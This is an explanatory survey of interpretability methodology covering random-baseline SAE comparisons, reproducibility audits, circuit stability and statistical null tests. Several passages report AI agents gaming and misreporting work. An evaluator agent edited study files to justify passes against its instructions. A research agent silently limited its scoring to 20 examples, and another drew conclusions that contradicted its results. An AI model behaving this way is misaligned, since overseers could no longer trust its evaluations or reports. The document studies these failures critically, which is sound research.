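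*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* also tested how much a scorer depends on the description. A small model trained to score latents without seeing any description reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with descriptions. It could apparently pick up clues from how the test examples were constructed, which makes absolute scores on such data nearly uninformative. Rankings may be safer, since the study did not find that these clues changed which latents scored higher.

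Heap and colleagues found that a badly configured SAE can also have interpretability scores similar to those of a normal one. On Pythia-1B, they trained an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and only four active latents per input. Its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse than normal, but its interpretability scores were similar to normal. Cutting training to 1 million tokens also made reconstruction much worse, while interpretability scores in the earliest layers fell only slightly.

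### A fully random dictionary does worse

Chanin's audit is the closest thing to a published reply to Korznikov and colleagues. In it, Chanin compares a public SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an SAE whose encoder and decoder are both random, after adjusting the random SAE's activation threshold to match the public one's L0.

| Test | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.69 |
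| Probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Probing, five latents, larger set of tasks | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Editing | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The trained SAE scored best on every test, by margins much larger than the noise. This is consistent with the results for the frozen baselines, because at least half of the weights in each were trainable. The results suggest that the benchmarks can show whether an SAE has learned anything, but are poor at measuring how much. A probing score of 0.74 might impress someone who assumed that a random dictionary would score 0.5.

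Chanin's synthetic tests, in which the true features are known, support the same conclusion. SAEs with better probing scores tended to have more accurate directions. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Tests with a known answer separate trained and random networks much more clearly, as Karvonen and colleagues showed by scoring how well Othello boards could be rebuilt. The position of the discs depends on the whole sequence of moves, so latents that only identify the latest move would not be enough to rebuild the board.

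If a trained SAE fails to beat a baseline on some test, that test cannot support a claim about the SAE's features, though the features may still be real. Beating the baseline shows only that training added something the test can detect. A dictionary with absorbed or mixed features could easily beat the baseline too.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design, with the same data and settings, and comparing their scores with the new design's on each test separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU, so this is practical for small models, but it would roughly quadruple the compute needed to train a large dictionary.

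Someone who relies on a single latent could repeat the search that found it on a dictionary with a frozen encoder. Suppose an assessor found the "avoiding suspicion" latent by looking for the latents most active on worrying transcripts. If the same search on the frozen dictionary also found a latent with an equally convincing label, the search itself would be a likely source of the original label, and the assessor would need evidence from new transcripts before trusting the original latent.

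## Re-running published and AI-written interpretability studies

A dictionary is usually one step in a longer study, and the other steps can fail too. The code may not run, or it may score different examples from the ones the paper describes. Reviewers seldom have time to run the code, so they judge most studies by the paper alone. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, ran the code of 30 interpretability studies to see what reviewers would miss by only reading.

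### Scoring 30 studies by running them

Ten of the studies were code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers. An AI research agent wrote the other 20. Ten of these were replications, in which the agent received a published hypothesis to test, and the other ten addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

Bai and colleagues built an automated evaluator, MechEvalAgent, on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It works through a pass-or-fail checklist with three dimensions:

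- Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the study justifies its choices and reports uncertainty.
- Reproducibility covers whether the code runs and computes the right thing, and whether a fresh session that can't see the original report gets numbers within 5% of it.
- Generalisability covers whether the finding holds for at least one example on a new model and one on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

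MechEvalAgent judged each study three times and counted an item as failed if it failed even once. Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. A study that failed an item could still have correct findings, since some items are minor, such as whether the code repeats itself. The reproducibility figure is also high partly because there are about ten reproducibility items. If each failed independently 20% of the time, 89% of studies would fail at least one.

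| | AI replications | AI open questions | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist items passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Studies that reported uncertainty adequately | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and human experts | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time a human expert needed | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

The human experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them judged each study. About three-quarters of items passed, and two judges passing items at random at that rate would agree about 62% of the time, so agreement of just over 80% is good but not as high as it sounds. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found and reported 51 more. Agreement fell to about 45% for versions that could read a study but not run it, partly because they marked too many items as failures.

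Not all of the 51 extra failures are clear errors. On the item about repeated code, MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed only 30–40% of the time. MechEvalAgent also tended to be lenient. In early runs, it sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files.

### A correlation of 0.66 that came back as 0.72

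In one of the AI replications, the research agent looked for the circuit (the small set of network components responsible for a behaviour) that turns "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". It reported a "logit correlation" of 0.66 for the circuit. When MechEvalAgent repeated the work, it found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72 in all three runs. The difference of about 9% exceeded the 5% tolerance, which allowed only 0.63 to 0.69.

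The cause was a single line of code that limited the research agent's scoring to the first 20 examples, which the agent did not mention. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The human expert who checked this study noticed nothing wrong.

The replication is not evidence against the circuit. If the metric is an ordinary correlation across independent examples, 20 examples give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85, and 0.72 is well inside it. The three matching runs don't make the gap more significant, since they all used the same data. The report's faults were that it misdescribed its method and gave a number to two decimal places when 20 examples could barely determine the first. An error bar would have made the excess precision obvious.

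### AI-written and human-written studies failed differently

The worst failures in the AI-written studies were conclusions that contradicted their own results. One replication studied how a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed circuit, but the circuit alone kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, which means it slightly favored the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent's conclusion came from the published result in its training data.

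In another AI-written study, on how models handle unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. This study had also failed its own check, and its conclusion did not account for the failure.

Most of the examples that Bai and colleagues describe from the human repositories are missing or broken files. One project on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of its published evaluations, including its tests of robustness to attack. Another, on how models track characters' beliefs, had a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. These problems prevent others from checking the results, but they are not evidence that the results are false. Ten repositories are also too few to estimate a failure rate for the field.

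Code that stops with an error is the least worrying failure because it is obvious. The agent's code often hit early errors, such as arrays of the wrong shape, which the agent then fixed. A number that doesn't reproduce is more serious because the original code may have run without any warning, as in the acronym study.

### Results that return but do not generalise

A result can also be reproduced exactly and still hold only for the model and data in the original study. All the generalisability failures that Bai and colleagues recorded were in human repositories. This is probably weak evidence about the quality of human research, since many of those repositories contained code written for one particular type of network, while the AI-written tasks did not depend on one. The test was also easy to pass, because the evaluator could try up to three alternative models or datasets and needed only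 one successful example.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) is a more demanding re-test of a published finding that a language model writing a rhyming poem plans the rhyme word before it starts the line. On open models, the re-test reproduced the shape of the original graph of an intervention's effect, but did not find the features for planned words that the original study had located at the line break. The original study did not report the intervention strength or the baseline probabilities, so the re-test used guesses for both. It also used smaller models, of at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the mechanism may exist only in larger ones.

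Some parts of a finding can also generalise better than others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. These heads appeared at about the same point in training every time, after roughly 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. It is therefore safer to claim that Pythia models develop such a head early in training than to claim that it appears in a particular layer.

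### Circuits change with the data and the settings

The results of the usual methods for finding circuits depend on the data and the settings, even though these methods don't train a tool and so can't be undertrained. To score a connection between two components, a researcher replaces its signal with the signal from an altered input and measures how much the model's output changes. The researcher then averages the scores over many inputs and keeps the highest-scoring connections. Scoring every connection exactly takes a lot of compute, so most researchers approximate the scores with gradients.

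Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable discovered circuits are. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its chat version on three tasks: choosing the right name, matching a verb to its subject, and predicting a year later than one in the prompt. They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the circuit search on each dataset.

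They compared circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Circuits found on resampled data had an average similarity of 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and reworded prompts (0.799). The gap between resampled and new data is odd, because resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new data. The averages may not be comparable, since Méloux and colleagues did not reword the prompts for the verb task.

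Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On the year task with the Llama chat model, changing how the search combined scores across inputs and what it substituted for each signal shrank the circuit from 28 connections to 10. The two versions shared only three connections, for a J of 0.086. The difference in size accounts for part of this, since J could not have exceeded 0.36. But the two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so there was no reason to prefer either on accuracy.

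The lowest figure, 0.071 on the name task, is less informative because the circuits there disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs. Neither circuit explained the behaviour, so there was little reason to expect them to match.

The instability begins with the individual scores. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores on GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied across inputs by about half its average size. With the gradient approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 inputs reduces this noise tenfold, but small differences still determine which connections near the cut-off are kept. Rewording a text can similarly change which latents near a TopK cut-off are selected.

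They suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average J is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, and stress that this threshold is tentative. It seems a sensible minimum for the methods they tested, which all belong to one family. But J weights all connections equally, so a circuit could fail the test even if its most important connections are stable.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends a similar check for automated interpretability scores. Researchers would repeat the scoring with different random draws and see whether the same latents rank highest more often than expected by chance.

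### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem, since several of its methods, not only SAEs, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate because it comes from a limited sample of inputs and interventions. Under this approach, researchers would report the explanation's uncertainty and compare it with a null obtained by running the same analysis on a system that lacks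 the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights or a dataset with shuffled labels.

If m out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random networks match the trained network, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. The paper applied this test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an early Google language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. As with the token latents in random Pythia models, much of the information comes from the words themselves, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence that BERT computed it.

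Beating a null is still not enough if several explanations fit equally well. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input (0 or 1) to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, a circuit with only B, and a circuit with both all reproduce the network's output on every input. Researchers can distinguish these circuits by intervening on the units. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A.

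Either this kind of redundancy or noisy scores could explain why Méloux and colleagues found two nearly separate circuits that worked equally well. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

One objection is that these failures belong to particular methods, so the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This answers the objection only in part, because error bars would probably not have exposed the L1 crosscoder's false chat-only latents. A random network would also have been the wrong null, since the useful comparison was with the base model. A null therefore helps only when researchers have already thought of the right alternative explanation.

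The paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. That exemption seems right, but much work with dictionaries starts as exploration, and a label from an exploratory search can easily end up in a safety report as a finding.

### How often do published claims hold up?

AI agents could in principle re-test enough published claims to give a success rate for the field. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents re-test claims from 16 recent interpretability papers, giving them each claim but not the paper or its code. Human experts scored the best system between 83% and 92% on four aspects of its work, such as experimental design and data use. These scores measure how well the agents did the re-tests. An agent could score highly by showing convincingly that a claim fails, so the scores don't show how many of the claims held.

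Agreement with a published result is also weak evidence that an agent has confirmed it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component does in six published circuits. It often matched the human explanations. But when they asked the model about the name-choosing circuit, it could list the components and their roles from memory. The agent never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task.

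When an agent's re-run disagrees with a published paper, the error can be in the paper. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may still fit the narrower task that the original study used.

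Success rates exist for other fields, but they are hard to interpret too. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent reproduced 1,694 of 2,190 claims (77.4%) from 20 papers, including studies of cancer incidence and survival. Of the 420 claims it failed to reproduce, the study attributes 251 to problems with the data, 47 to analyses described too vaguely, and 48 to the agent's own mistakes.

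*RECLAIM* (2026), which tests agents on machine learning papers, found that some runs measured the wrong thing or just repeated a number from the released files. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper, so even a careful agent would have had to guess which one produced the published result.
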